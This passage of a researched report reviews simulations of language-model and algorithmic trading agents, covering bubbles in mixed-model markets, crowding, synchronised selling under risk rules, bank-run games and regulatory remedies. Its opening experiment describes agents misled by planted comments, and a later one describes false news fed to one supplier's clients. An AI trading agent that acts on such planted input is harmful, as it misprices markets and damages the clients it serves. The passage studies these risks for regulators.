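The next experiment also gave every agent eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, the price in markets made up entirely of language models was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

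This is a harsh test because the comments told the agents what to do and nobody contradicted them, whereas investors in a real market usually hear several accounts at once. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size.

### Bubbles in markets with mixed models

Some economists have studied whether AI traders create bubbles as people do. In the early experiment *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models stuck more closely to an asset's true value than people do and didn't reproduce large bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and got much more varied results.

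Their market has six agents, who forecast the price of a share over 50 rounds and earn more for accurate forecasts. The share pays a dividend that averages 3 a round, and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The market price is

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so an over-optimistic forecast nearly comes true. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people produced bubbles in five of six markets.

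When all six agents used the same model, three of the 15 models kept the price at or very near 60. Five models produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three rounds, and most of these models did so in every run. The other seven produced no bubbles but made smaller errors in their prices or forecasts. The least capable models couldn't extrapolate a trend well enough to create a bubble, and the most capable ones mostly worked out the true value.

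Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six had produced bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in 52% of the runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

The stable models changed their behaviour when they shared a market with a bubble-prone one. Gemini 3 Flash had always forecast 60 when every agent in the market ran the same model. Placed with five agents running the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B, it began to predict what the others would forecast and followed the trend. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, so it earned less and dampened the swings.

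A regulator who had tested Gemini only against copies of itself would have approved it as perfectly stable. Similarly, a bank's test of a trading agent is probably not very informative unless the simulated market includes agents that behave badly.

### Crowding and selling at the same time

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates thousands of clients who each have an AI agent managing their savings, a setup closer to a product that banks might sell. Every day the agents react to the share prices of 20 large American companies, which follow patterns drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. The agents' trades then push prices further. One AI supplier serves about 80% of the clients, a figure taken from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

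Each agent assesses which shares to favour, with results that partly depend on its AI supplier, and runs an automatic risk check. Half of the clients have a rule that sells shares when prices become volatile, and 30% have a rule that halves their holdings after a 15% loss. Clients also consult their agents more often after a big market move.

The clients' opinions are only as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Even if a great many suppliers shared the clients equally, that number would rise only to 3.5, because different suppliers' models also produce similar opinions.

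In this model, the agents' similar opinions mostly cause crowding rather than crashes. An agent that favors one company sells shares in others to buy it, so a few companies' prices move too far while the market as a whole hardly moves. The market falls when the risk checks require many clients to cut their holdings on the same day, whatever their opinions.

Kohli measures the five-day fall in the market that the agents cause in the worst 1% of cases. The fall is 0.6% if agents manage 1% of the market, 1.4% if they manage 5%, and 2.2% if they manage 15%. It would be a third to a half smaller if the agents had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered days. Ordinary measures of volatility barely change, so a regulator who watched only those would miss this risk.

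The simulation can also test remedies.

| Remedy, if agents manage 5% of the market | Change in the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten AI suppliers | No clear change |
| Add random variation to agents' opinions | Up to 12% larger |
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Spread each trade over ten days | 36% smaller |
| Cap agents' total trading once it passes a threshold | 27% to 59% smaller |
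| Give clients' risk rules varied settings | 52% smaller |
| Five-day trades, varied settings and a moderate cap together | 63% smaller |

The tightest cap works well but restricts trading on more than half of all days. When Kohli combines a looser cap with the other two remedies, the cap restricts trading on less than 1% of days because selling is already less synchronised. The combination has no measurable cost to clients and reduces the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions.

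The best remedy also depends on the type of risk rule. For rules that react to volatile prices, varying the settings across clients works better because it stops clients from all reacting at the same point. Slower selling works better for rules that react to losses, since each sale is then less likely to cause the next client's loss.

Variety among suppliers still helps when false news reaches only one supplier's clients. When Kohli feeds false pessimistic news to the clients of one supplier, the market falls by about 1% if that supplier serves 80% of the clients and by 0.2% if it serves 10%. If the false news reaches every supplier, variety makes no difference.

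In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing a tenth of the market would have added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of about 40%. With the combined remedies, they would have added 2.5 points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents slightly raised the market's lowest point because they sold early and had started buying again before the market reached it.

The finding that model variety doesn't prevent market-wide selling calls for caution because the agents are sets of rules without language models, and the simulation separates the risk rules from the AI suppliers by design. In practice, thousands of clients might ask the same chatbot for a sensible loss limit and all get the answer 15%, which would make the supplier the source of the synchronised rules too. Still, the distinction between similar opinions and similar rules is useful, and it fits the events of August 2007, when funds with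 their own models had to sell at the same time.

### Why the results disagree

Simulations give conflicting evidence on whether AI would calm or unsettle markets. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, shows that much depends on the type of agent. It puts Q-learning programs and language models into the same game, in which investors decide whether to take their money out of a fund. As in a bank run, the more investors leave, the worse off those who stay are.

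When the fund had some risk of default, the Q-learning programs took their money out too often. For example, suppose leaving pays £100, while staying pays £120 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of £108. A program that hits a default early lowers its estimate for staying, leaves, and rarely tries staying again, so the estimate remains too low. The researchers call this the "hot stove effect". The language models reasoned about the average and were broadly unaffected.

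The language models had trouble when the right choice depended on what the others would do. Copies of the same model with the same instructions guessed differently, so some left the fund and others stayed, and the outcome was hard to predict. Their guesses became more alike when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund's health. This is the reverse of the usual worry that shared information makes investors act alike, and the result probably holds only when the main uncertainty is about other investors.

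Instructions and settings can matter as much as the type of agent. Adding one sentence to GPT-4's instructions changed how much it charged, and a hint about profits made the Federal Reserve's agents copy each other. Qwen3-14B, which was prone to producing bubbles, no longer did so when its step-by-step reasoning was turned off.

Market rules matter too. In Kohli's model, each extra sale moves the price by less than the one before. When agents hold strong opinions, their scattered trades absorb some of the common selling, so greater variety among suppliers can even make the market's worst falls slightly larger. This effect mostly disappears if every sale moves the price by the same amount.

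The experiments also use "herding" to mean different things. Hansen and Lee count agents as herding only if they ignore their own information to copy others, while Ross and colleagues study agents that act alike because they think alike. Language models could easily do little of the first and a lot of the second, so the two results don't really conflict.

### What carries over to real markets

The pricing experiments have the best support outside the laboratory, because margins at German petrol stations gradually rose when both local rivals had pricing software. Neither the experiments nor the petrol station data are conclusive alone, but both suggest the same mechanism.

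Nobody has a similar check for the trading experiments, because outsiders don't know which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein argues that the results are still credible for real markets because people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, but algorithms don't. That is a fair point about a Q-learning program, but the simulated market is artificial. In real markets, firms switch off programs that lose money, new competitors arrive, and share values don't follow a formula.

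The point is weaker for language models, because their training data may include accounts of the classic experiments. Some of their correct answers in these tests could therefore come from memory, though Anand and colleagues think memory does not easily explain the mixed behaviour they saw. Several of the models are also much less capable than current ones. This probably makes the colour mistake less relevant, but Ross and colleagues would expect newer models to act more alike.

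The simulations leave out things that could make real markets safer or more dangerous. Kohli's clients can't borrow, although debt was a large part of the trouble in 2007, and the model includes only large American companies, whose shares are unusually easy to sell. On the other hand, it has no investors who buy when agents are selling too cheaply.

The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how likely or how large a crash would be. The experiments are more useful for comparing remedies, because the same simplifications apply to every version. They suggest that a regulator should ask about agents' risk rules and how fast they trade, as well as who supplied the model. Kohli proposes an index based on the agents' total trading, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices. In 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen features, the index explained just over half of the variation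 in later selling, while the concentration of AI suppliers explained none. A regulator could compute the index without seeing any single client's trades if firms labelled their agents' orders.

### Project Logos

The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two of the BIS's innovation centres are building an artificial market in which language models manage portfolios, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). They will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, looking at how each interprets information, divides its money and responds to limits over time.

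The aims on BIS's *Project Logos* poster include finding what makes the agents act alike, checking whether they amplify stress, and trying out interventions. In April 2026, Breeden told MPs that the Bank's work with other countries on trading agents would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse, Insurance Journal reports. The planned result is a proof-of-concept report. The project page, last updated on 4 June 2026, describes the work as ongoing and gives no findings.

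Logos could fill an important gap, because Kohli's model has realistic portfolios but no language models, and most experiments with language models have only one asset. Logos will be more informative if it mixes models from several suppliers, as Saxena and colleagues did, and lets the agents choose their own risk rules. The Bank could then see whether agents that start with different instructions end up with the same loss limit.
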